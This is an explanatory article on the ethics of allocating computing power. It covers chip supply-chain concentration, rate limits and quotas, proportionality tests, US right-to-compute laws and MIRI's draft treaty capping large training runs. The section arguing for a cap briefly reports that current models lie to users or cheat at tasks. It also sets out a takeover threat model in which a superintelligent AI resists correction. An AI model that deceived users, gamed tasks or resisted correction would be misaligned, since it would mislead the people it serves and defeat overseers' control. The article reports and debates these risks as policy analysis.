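# The ethics of allocating computing power and restricting access to it

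## What compute is and the ways access to it is limited

Compute is the computing power that people use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Compute is expensive and a few companies own most of it, so those companies and the governments that regulate them decide who may use it and how much. The ethical questions are when it is wrong to limit other people's use, whether concentrated ownership makes a limit worse, and how to divide compute fairly.

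### Chips, operations and users

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. The H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, can do at most 990 trillion of them a second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, and assumes that chips reach about 30 per cent of their top speed in practice. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 2,100 years to do the training, and 20,000 of them would need 39 days. Renting the chips at the paper's price of $5.60 each per hour would cost about $100 million. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

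Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for its users. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but users ask for billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference. The balance may differ inside the leading developers. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed to reports that something like 60 per cent of these companies' compute goes to research and development. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between serving its current customers and developing its next model.

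Older internet services seldom faced this choice. A heavy user of an online word processor costs the provider little more than a light one, so flat monthly fees work. With AI, Heim explains, a person who uses the service ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, and ten times as many people using it ten times as heavily need close to a hundred times the compute. Developers measure this use in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads or writes. A chip processing one person's tokens cannot process another's at the same time. When demand exceeds supply, a provider cannot give everyone unlimited use, and if it sets no rule, it has in effect chosen first come, first served.

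### Who can refuse whom

Computing power depends on a chain of companies, each of which can refuse to supply the next. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the circuits on the most advanced chips. It can refuse to sell them to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that usually makes the chips designed by companies such as Nvidia and AMD. TSMC can refuse to make a designer's chips, and it won't build a factory before it has customers for it because, according to Heim, a new factory without enough customers to keep it 80 per cent busy would bankrupt the company. Nvidia chooses which cloud companies to supply. Those companies can refuse to rent chips to an AI developer, and the developer can refuse to serve a user.

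If one developer turns a user away, the user can try another or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy. The user can run that model without the developer's help but still needs chips from a supplier. Governments can order any company in the supply chain to refuse a customer.

Some companies operate at several stages of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. A small developer that rents computing power from Google, for instance, is renting from a competitor. The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), have reason to move into earlier stages of the chain too. Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design chips for their own services. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia but, according to *Artificial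 Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), also strengthens firms that already control the cloud and its customers.

How much a refusal hurts depends on how many other sellers there are. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities also use. It squares each firm's share of a market and adds up the results:

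HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. American antitrust agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Link | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent in equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
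| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

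Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share of AI chips, 86 per cent, so the table uses the square of that share as a lower bound on concentration. The cloud figure is based on revenue from all cloud services rather than on installed AI chips, and the last row on traffic through a single platform, so both are rough. Even so, concentration is much lower among the services users can choose between than in advanced packaging, where chip designers mostly cannot switch suppliers.

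A bottleneck can hurt people when an input's price rises or when suppliers refuse to sell it. Akimitsu distinguishes the two cases by the input's share of a product's cost. If that share is θ, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need and that comes almost entirely from China, is a negligible share of a chip's cost. Its price could double with little effect on that cost, but a chip factory can't run without it. Chips, by contrast, are the most costly item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), so a rise in their price also raises the cost of renting them.

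### The forms a limit can take

A ban forbids supply outright, while a licence requirement forbids it unless an authority agrees. China has used both on gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

A quota gives each user a fixed amount of compute. Windsurf, a coding tool, moved its customers to daily and weekly quotas in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Similarly, a rate limit caps use within a set, usually short, period. That same month, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes.

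Price limits access to compute to those who are able and willing to pay. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, found that the hourly rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months in the spring of 2026. By late November, however, sellers had unsold servers and rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

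In a refusal to deal, a supplier itself chooses not to serve a customer or allow a kind of use. Anthropic did this when it stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. Contract terms can have the same effect. The cloud company CoreWeave began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, which effectively turns away start-ups that cannot plan that far ahead.

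These limits differ in what a person can do about them. A customer can wait out a rate limit or save up for a higher price, but not wait out a permanent ban. Some limits are also harder to notice. A developer can lower its model's default effort per answer, or route easy questions to a cheaper model, and many users will never know they are getting less compute.

### Four properties that make compute easy to control

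Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a more effective target for policy than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They base this argument on four properties of compute.

Large computing clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. Satellites can usually find these buildings, although an owner could put one underground, and satellite images do not show what the chips are computing.

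Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the network cable. Published ideas are harder to control. The United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed, and a model that thousands of people have downloaded is about as hard to recall.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and chips have known speeds, so lawmakers can set numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One weakness, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves.

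Finally, compute has a concentrated supply chain. A government that wants to control advanced chips needs the cooperation of a few firms that newcomers cannot quickly replace. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

All four properties concern whether control is feasible. They would help a careful safety regulator, a government that wants to silence its critics and a company that wants to deny a rival computing power about equally. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls. That would spare nearly everyone, since by their estimate high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips made in 2022.

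### When a limit is unreasonable

Calling a limit unreasonable needs a standard, and courts in many countries already have one for limits on rights, the proportionality test. The British judge Lord Reed gave a much-used version of it in 2013, drawing on Canadian law, and UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets it out. Put plainly, and widened from legal rights to anyone's use of compute, it has four questions:

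1. Is the aim important enough to justify a limit?
2. Does the limit contribute to that aim?
3. Would a milder measure have served the aim well enough?
4. Are the burdens in proportion to the benefit, counting only the benefit that this limit will in fact bring?

A limit that fails on any one of these questions is unreasonable. English courts require only a logical connection at the second question, so the size of the limit's contribution to its aim matters mostly at the fourth. At the third, the milder measure must be one that would work without imposing too great a burden, because, as the American judge Harry Blackmun observed, an imaginative judge can nearly always think of something a little less restrictive.

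The case before Lord Reed looks much like an order to cut off a cloud customer. In 2009 the British Treasury told the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) set the order aside by five votes to four. Nobody disputed the aim, but the majority found no good reason to single out Bank Mellat, because the risk came with international banking in general and comparable banks posed it too. Lord Reed was in the minority. Judges can agree on the test's questions and still disagree about the answers, so the test is more useful for organising an argument than for settling it.

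The English Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a total ban on a person's internet use is always disproportionate, even for sex offenders, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Full internet ban for sex offenders ruled unlawful* (2011). American courts review some limits on rights under a harsher standard, strict scrutiny. These tests bind governments. The law does not normally require a private company's rate limit to pass them, but the four questions still make sense as ethical questions to ask the company.

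A limit can also be wrong because of how it is imposed. Bank Mellat also won, by six votes to three, on the ground that the Treasury had given it no notice and no chance to reply beforehand. Health care has a fuller account of such duties, since insurers and public health services refuse people treatment every day. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* describes four conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed in 1997 under the name "accountability for reasonableness". Decision-makers must give reasons that a fair-minded person could accept as relevant, they must publish those reasons, people must be able to appeal, and someone must enforce the first three conditions.

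*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* attributes the framework's appeal to people finding it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles. That is probably true, but somebody still has to decide which reasons are relevant, and *The ethical canary* reports that critics find the framework too vague on this point. A cloud company could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still favour its biggest customers. The framework should therefore be used alongside the four questions and cannot replace them.

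### A student's share of the cluster

Most limits on compute are more routine than an export ban. Many universities run a cluster, a set of linked machines that staff and students share through a queue. Grand Valley State University's *Resource Allocation Policy* bars any user from taking more than 75 per cent of a group of machines at once. In the ordinary group the limit is six machines, which implies a total of eight. Any job stops automatically after five days. A student who wanted all eight machines to meet a thesis deadline could still use only six at a time.

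The university says it wants to keep any one person from monopolising the cluster, and that aim is hard to object to. The cap helps, though less than it may seem to. When one user reaches it, two machines remain free, but a second user can take both, and a third then has to wait.

A milder measure than a cap is to move heavy users down the queue. Under Michigan State University's *job policies*, the scheduling software is meant to balance use among all users, and such a system can do this without setting a ceiling. That would suit the student better, especially at three in the morning, when nobody else is waiting. But queue order matters only when machines come free. Unless the software can interrupt running jobs, a student who got in first could hold all eight machines for five days, which the cap prevents.

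The burden is modest, since work that divides evenly takes only a third longer on six machines than on eight. The five-day stop could be worse for users because a long job might lose all its progress, but they can save their work at intervals and resume. Imperial College London's *General Comments* give this advice to taught students, whose jobs the college's cluster stops after four days. Overall, Grand Valley's cap looks reasonable, with some doubt about the machines left idle at night.

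The university's procedure is fairly good. It publishes the rule with its reason, and users can request an exception by help ticket. But it gives no criteria beyond "critical research or projects" and names nobody to whom a student could appeal a refusal. Imperial College London is stricter because students cannot apply for its central machines themselves. A supervisor has to apply on their behalf, so a student whose supervisor does not answer email may go without access.

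### Six views

The university case is easy partly because one institution owns the machines, pays for them and is accountable to the people who use them. When no single institution does all three, people disagree about which aims count, whose burdens matter and who should decide.

Some people consider computing a liberty, close to speech and property, so they think any limit on it needs an exceptional justification. Others would leave ordinary computing alone and cap only the largest uses, because they fear what the most powerful AI might do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a cap in detail. The national-security view is that a state may withhold compute from rival states that could use it to build military strength. Defenders of markets want owners and prices to determine who gets compute, because owners bear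 the costs and prices show who values the chips most. Critics of private power respond that it is wrong for people to depend on a few owners, even if those owners never cut anyone off. Egalitarians believe everyone has a claim to a share of compute, whether or not they can pay for it.

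## The view that limits on computing violate liberty

People who regard computing as a liberty think that anyone who wants to limit it must justify doing so. On this view, people need no reason to use their own computers, just as they need no reason to write a letter, and a government needs a very good reason to stop them. Some American state legislators have introduced "right to compute" bills based on this idea. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traces their movement to earlier campaigns for the right to use encryption and to run computers that mine cryptocurrency.

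The argument starts from two rights that most people accept, property and free expression. A computer is property, and its owner uses it to write, publish, calculate and keep secrets, so using it exercises both rights. A limit on computing can therefore restrict expression even if it is not aimed at what anyone says, just as rationing paper would limit what newspapers could print.

Steve Cobb, who drafted a model policy for the movement, adds that the law already forbids the harmful things people do with computers. He says, "You have the right to do something until you violate somebody else's rights." On this view, the state should punish fraud committed with a computer as it does any other fraud, without restricting the computer itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that a right to compute would reverse the burden of proof and make innovators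 "innocent until proven guilty".

The comparison with paper also shows a gap in the argument. Rationing paper would severely limit what a newspaper could publish, but a fire code for its printing works would not, even though the code restricts a building that people use for expression. Supporters therefore need to show that a particular limit hinders expression, not only that computers are useful for it. An argument from property rights alone is weaker, since governments routinely regulate buildings and cars on ordinary grounds.

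### The hacker ethic

A precursor of this view was the unwritten code of a group of programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s and 1960s, which the journalist Steven Levy (1984) called the hacker ethic in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*. "Hacker" then meant a devoted programmer, not a criminal who breaks into other people's systems. The code's first rule was that access to computers should be "unlimited and total". Other rules were that information should be free and that people should mistrust authority.

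The students followed these principles on the TX-0, a machine worth about a million dollars. One student, Bob Wagner, spent two or three months writing 3,000 lines of code to make it do the work of a desk calculator that cost a thousandth as much. He then used the program to do his homework, and his professor gave him a zero for using a computer. Some people at MIT considered the project a misuse of valuable machine time. The hackers thought that any interesting project justified using the machine, and that nobody should need approval first.

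That is close to Thierer's burden of proof, but the hackers were not defending owners. These students wanted to use the TX-0, which belonged to somebody else, and they took a relaxed view of property in general. When their model railway club needed electronic parts, a few members would take them after dark, and according to Levy none of the hackers seemed to consider this stealing.

They mistrusted companies and universities as well as governments. They particularly resented IBM, whose machines at MIT stood behind ropes that only authorised staff could cross. A law that protects owners against the government would let IBM keep restricting access in this way.

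The ethic also provided no way to handle scarcity, since two groups cannot both have unlimited use of one computer. The hackers got some late-night time on one of the IBM machines, and they competed with its staff programmers over who could use the most computer time.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana became the first state to enact a right to compute on 16 April 2025, when its governor signed a bill by Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The legislature declares that the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources (Montana Code Annotated, *Legislative findings*, 2025).

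The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computing resources very broadly, as any digital or analog tool, system or infrastructure that helps people compute, or store, send or use data. The definition covers laptops, encryption algorithms and hyperscalers' data centres, and it seems to cover slide rules too.

The working part of the act is a single sentence, which appears in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025). Government actions that restrict people's ability to own computational resources privately, or to use them for lawful purposes, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

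- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending nuisances from data centres

The list is open, so a court could accept other interests.

The sentence awkwardly describes the restrictions as ones "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights and so must pass the test. It could also mean that only restrictions that infringe those rights must pass, in which case the act may add little to what the state constitution already protects. The findings support the broader reading because they apply the test to "any restrictions".

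The act protects computing only for "lawful purposes," so the state can make a use of computers illegal and then argue that the act no longer protects it. A court would probably resist this argument, since accepting it would mean the act protects almost nothing. But the act is an ordinary statute, and a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions.

The Montana act also requires a risk management policy from anyone whose "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant or a water system. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised standard, but the operator need not write it until after the system is running. A system is critical if it makes, or plays a substantial part in making, a "consequential decision", a term the legislature did not define.

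Zolnikov's bill in the Montana Legislature was stricter on this point when he introduced it. It required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. It also required them to review and test a plan each year for running the facility without AI. Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown requirement with the risk policy.

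Other changes gave the government more freedom to restrict computing. Under the first version, only interests in "public health or safety" could justify a restriction, and fees were among the government actions that had to pass the test. The final act dropped both requirements. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, mistakenly praised Montana's law for the shutdown mechanism and annual review that the legislature had removed.

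### Bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, has published a model law called the *Right to Compute Act*. It has the same test as Montana's law and almost the same definitions, but omits the duty on infrastructure operators. Similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina had not become law by early December 2026, and only Ohio's could still pass.

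New Hampshire's HB 1124 is the clearest of them. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) adds privacy to property and expression, and it would forbid government to restrict computing "or otherwise infringe" a person's rights. That wording avoids Montana's ambiguity by treating a restriction on computing as an infringement in itself. A House committee backed the bill by 15 votes to none, and the House passed it on 11 March 2026. Of the 108 public submissions counted in Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), 96 opposed it. The New Hampshire General Court's record shows that the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

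The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) would bind state agencies and local governments but not the state legislature, which its definition of a state agency leaves out. The legislature could therefore still ban data centres, though a town could not easily do so. A committee sent an amended version to the full House on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and there is no record of a House vote since. WVXU's *Republicans pass bill on authority of Ohio attorney general* (2026) shows that the legislature was still passing laws in early December, so the bill had a few weeks left in the two-year session that began in January 2025.

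South Carolina's bill, H. 4657, almost certainly died in committee. It went to a House committee on 13 January 2026, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). It was still there in March. Legislators were due to finish for the year on 14 May, and the SC Policy Council's *S.C. Senate waters down data center reform* (2026) said legislation could not advance after that date without a special session.

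Members of the Local Solutions Support Center, a network that opposes state limits on local power, say in Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block* that these bills copy ALEC's model. They are largely right, but Ohio's drafters must have looked at Montana's act too, because their bill includes the infrastructure duty that ALEC's model omits and repeats Montana's reference to an AI standard numbered "4200", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.

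### Strict scrutiny, step by step

Montana's test is a form of strict scrutiny, which American courts generally reserve for limits on the most fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech. As MultiState explains, the government bears the burden of proof, which is very hard to meet. Most economic regulation in the United States is much easier to defend, because the challenger has to show that the rule has no rational link to a legitimate aim.

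Applied to computing, strict scrutiny has four steps:

1. Does the rule restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing? If it does not, the test does not apply.
2. Is the government pursuing an interest of the highest order? Saving money or tidy record-keeping would not normally be enough.
3. Can the government demonstrate, with evidence, that the restriction is necessary to that interest?
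4. Is the restriction narrowly tailored? It fails if a milder rule would work, or if it catches a lot of harmless activity.

Unlike the proportionality test described earlier, strict scrutiny has no separate final step for weighing burdens against benefits. A two-minute registration form for home servers could fail because its purpose was trivial, even though it would hardly trouble anyone. A very heavy restriction could pass if the danger was great enough and nothing milder would work.

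**A duty to report large training runs.** Illinois has a similar law. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), it requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if the risk of death or serious injury is imminent. Suppose Montana went further and required developers to report every training run above a high threshold.

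A ban on unreported training runs would probably have to pass the test, because Montana's act counts any "condition" that restricts the use of computers as a government action, though the state could argue that the ban restricts nothing, since a developer that files the report can still train its model. The state surely has a compelling interest in being warned of AI that could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. Officials also need the reports, since they cannot tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing. Voluntary reporting would be less restrictive, but a developer could stop sending reports once they became embarrassing.

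The duty would probably survive if the threshold were high. Illinois's annual outside audits would be harder to defend, because the state would have to show that the reports alone were not enough. A developer might also object that being made to publish its safety plans restricts its freedom of expression.

All 18 Ohio communities that voted in November 2026 on whether to curb or ban data centres chose to do so, according to *Lame duck data center legislation?* (Henry, 2026). Under a law like Montana's, a town would have to show that such a ban served a compelling interest. Its best argument is noise, since the act accepts preventing nuisances as a compelling interest. In law, a nuisance is a use of land that unreasonably interferes with other people. Higher electricity bills across a region fit that definition less well.

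A complete ban would probably fail at the fourth step, because the town could instead limit noise and water use or keep data centres away from homes. A resolution by Congressman Ro Khanna, reported in Engadget's *Ro Khanna calls for the right to oppose data centers*, would let communities choose a buffer of 2,500 feet around homes, schools and hospitals. A buffer would have a better chance of passing this step because it is tied to the harm. Ohio's bill would be tougher on towns than Montana's act. Its list of compelling interests includes "remediating" nuisances but not preventing them, so a town might have to wait until the noise began before it could act.

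Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, objects that residents should decide because they bear the burdens. Supporters of a right to compute can reply that a majority may not vote away a right. But the neighbours have property rights too, and under Cobb's formula the data centre owner's freedom ends where it violates them. Anyone who accepts that formula should accept fairly strict rules on noise and pollution. The formula does rule out a ban that goes further than preventing injury to the neighbours, such as one that a town adopts because its residents dislike AI.

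Suppose a state prohibited anyone from privately owning more than a certain number of linked AI chips, perhaps 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold in one proposed treaty. Preventing a catastrophe is as compelling as an interest can be, but the need for the ban would be hard to prove because the catastrophe has not happened and experts disagree about how likely it is. A low ceiling would also restrict university laboratories and film studios whose work threatens nobody, and the state would have to explain why it could not register and inspect their clusters instead.

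The ban would most likely fail as long as inspection looks workable, but it could pass if the state showed that owners could easily hide dangerous training from inspectors. The state acts would not block a national ban, because they do not affect federal law.

The burden of proof is hardest to defend in this case. For ordinary harms, waiting for evidence is sensible, since a government can learn from the first few and then act. But if the first harm might be irreversible, proof from experience would come too late. Supporters fairly reply that a government could ban almost anything if imagining a disaster were enough. A court could take a middle course by accepting experiments and near misses as evidence. The words "demonstrably necessary" allow this, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

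### Governments are bound and companies are not

The acts restrict governments, but private companies own most of the machines, so Montana's act does not stop a cloud provider from cutting off a customer. The hackers would have found this odd, and some of the movement's supporters might too. Keith Ammon, the New Hampshire representative who sponsored HB 1124, told Pluribus News that "three giant companies controlling the whole space" would be dystopian.

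One reply is that governments are more dangerous than companies, because a state can fine or imprison people and close off every legal supplier at once, while a company's customers can usually go elsewhere. The last point holds for someone choosing a chatbot, but much less for a chip designer that needs TSMC.

Another reply is that a company that refuses a customer is exercising its own property rights. This is consistent, but it means that Montana's act would probably make private refusals harder to regulate. A law that made cloud companies serve every paying customer would restrict how owners use their machines, so under the act it would probably have to survive strict scrutiny.

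Ammon answers that regulation helps the giants because small firms cannot afford to comply. Hedger (2026), in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, similarly argues on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of large internet businesses, that the cost of complying can amount to a ban, whatever legislators intended. This is plausible for rules that apply to everyone, but it has little force against Illinois's law, which WTOP News reports is limited to models that bring in more than $500 million a year. That law exempts start-ups, and its costs fall mostly on the giants that Ammon worries about.

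The objection shows that people need more than a right against the state to compute if they want to keep access to computers, but it does not show that they lack that right.

### The laptop and the data centre

The examples that make a right to compute attractive are personal, such as writing on a laptop or encrypting a message, but the legal texts cover much more. Montana's definition includes "infrastructure" of any size. Ohio's bill protects "any person's" use and New Hampshire's protects "a person's rights", and American law usually counts a company as a person. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' warning that large corporations could benefit most.

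Supporters can answer that people do much of their computing in other people's data centres, so closing one could restrict those who use it to store photographs or run a chatbot, as well as its owner. Montana's act appears to allow for this, since it covers use by an owner's "invitees", which might include customers. But this reply bases the protection on the users' interests. Residents would have a far stronger complaint if their state cut them off from every cloud service than if their town kept out one data centre and they could still use others.

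The same test can also give different results for different machines. Noise from a data centre, unlike noise from a laptop, can keep a neighbourhood awake, so the government will find it easier to justify limits on the data centre. But the burden of proof can affect the outcome before any court reaches a decision. A small town that has to defend its noise rule against one of the world's richest companies may drop the rule to avoid the legal bill.

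Arizona has a narrower law, HB 2342, signed in April 2025. According to MultiState, it only stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. This protects the use that the argument from expression fits best, and it would leave almost all industrial regulation in place. But it gives a researcher who rents 30 chips for a month no claim against a rule that closes the data centre that houses them, even though her work is as lawful and as expressive as anything done on a laptop.

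## The view that the largest uses of compute should be capped

Supporters of a cap would forbid training runs above a fixed size because they think a large enough run could produce an AI that kills everyone. Under the right-to-compute acts, a government must prove that a restriction is necessary. Supporters of a cap would reverse that burden for the largest runs, forbidding them until there was good evidence that they were safe.

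### The argument for a cap

The argument has three premises:

1. A large enough training run could endanger everyone.
2. No one may impose such a risk on other people without their consent.
3. Compute is the input to AI that outsiders can check before the danger exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, defends the first premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four of its researchers published in November 2025. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such a system's behaviour would come from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than from code written line by line. Engineers cannot edit those numbers to give the system a chosen goal, so an AI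 able to resist correction might pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

MIRI cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. It also points to current models that lie to users or cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts. The survey records only opinions, and a model that cheats is far from being able to end civilisation. But the loss would be total and final, so even a modest probability of it is enough for the argument to hold.

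The mathematician Häggström (2025) supports the second premise in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by comparing AI developers to a taxi driver who asks to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. AI developers, however, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes they are risking.

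One way to judge whether a risk is small enough to accept is to calculate the expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives 8,000, but Häggström does not rest his case on that calculation, because philosophers dispute multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

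The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people impose risks of death on each other all the time, since anyone who drives to work might run somebody over and anyone who goes outside might spread a disease. This objection defeats the simplest form of the premise, but it is less effective against a narrower version that covers only large, irreversible risks to everyone. A commuter accepts roughly the same risk from other drivers that she imposes on them, and no crash causes human extinction. But Decker is right that the argument then depends on whose probabilities to believe.

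Requiring every person's consent is also a problem, because one objector could then stop any large engineering project. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. But a majority could vote to accept the risk.

The third premise explains why the cap applies to compute. MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a dangerous model might be impossible to contain once trained. A developer can, however, estimate in advance how many FLOP a training run will take, and an inspector can check that estimate against the chips being used.

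Even if all three premises are true, they support some limit on large runs, but not necessarily a ban. Governments could license developers instead, or build better defences. MIRI replies that regulators would have no sound basis for granting a licence because they, like developers, don't know how to make a superintelligence safe. It also expects some AI-enabled weapons to be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. The point about licences is a good one as long as nobody has a reliable safety test, but without such a test it would also be hard to know when to lift a ban.

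### What the agreement would forbid

The draft sets separate limits for training a new model and for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training.

At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 H100s at 50 per cent use do:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the time the 16 chips would need to reach it.

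| Amount of training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | About two weeks |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | About five months |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | About four years |

MIRI's own times are half as long, at 7.3 days for the lowest threshold and two years for the highest, because MIRI assumes a less precise kind of arithmetic that H100s do twice as fast. The draft would count each of those operations in full.

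Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be monitored, and each country would have 120 days to find and register them all. Big data centres could stay where they are, and their owners would keep the chips. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger monitored building and use it remotely. Running existing models would remain legal, but if inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

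A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and some of these could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

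A limit on compute alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. An international body would sort this research into monitored and banned classes. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and it exempts work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, that doesn't make AI more capable in general.

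The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under it could change the thresholds, subject to either country's veto, and that body's director could make urgent changes for 30 days. Other member states could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

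This makes the initial thresholds very important. China and the United States could each block the other's proposal to relax the cap. Either could also block a permanent tightening, even if new algorithms had made the old thresholds unsafe.

### Who the limits would touch

Under the agreement, people could keep using their current chatbots but would wait a long time for much better ones. Someone with a gaming computer would hardly notice the agreement. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so matching 16 H100s would take roughly 50 to 160 home computers.

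The cap would affect university researchers sooner. MIRI describes 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. A lab with three standard servers of eight H100s each would exceed the threshold. Its students could do small training runs without approval, though on monitored machines. At 50 per cent use, the 24 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in under ten days, so a student planning a two-week run would need approval from two governments.

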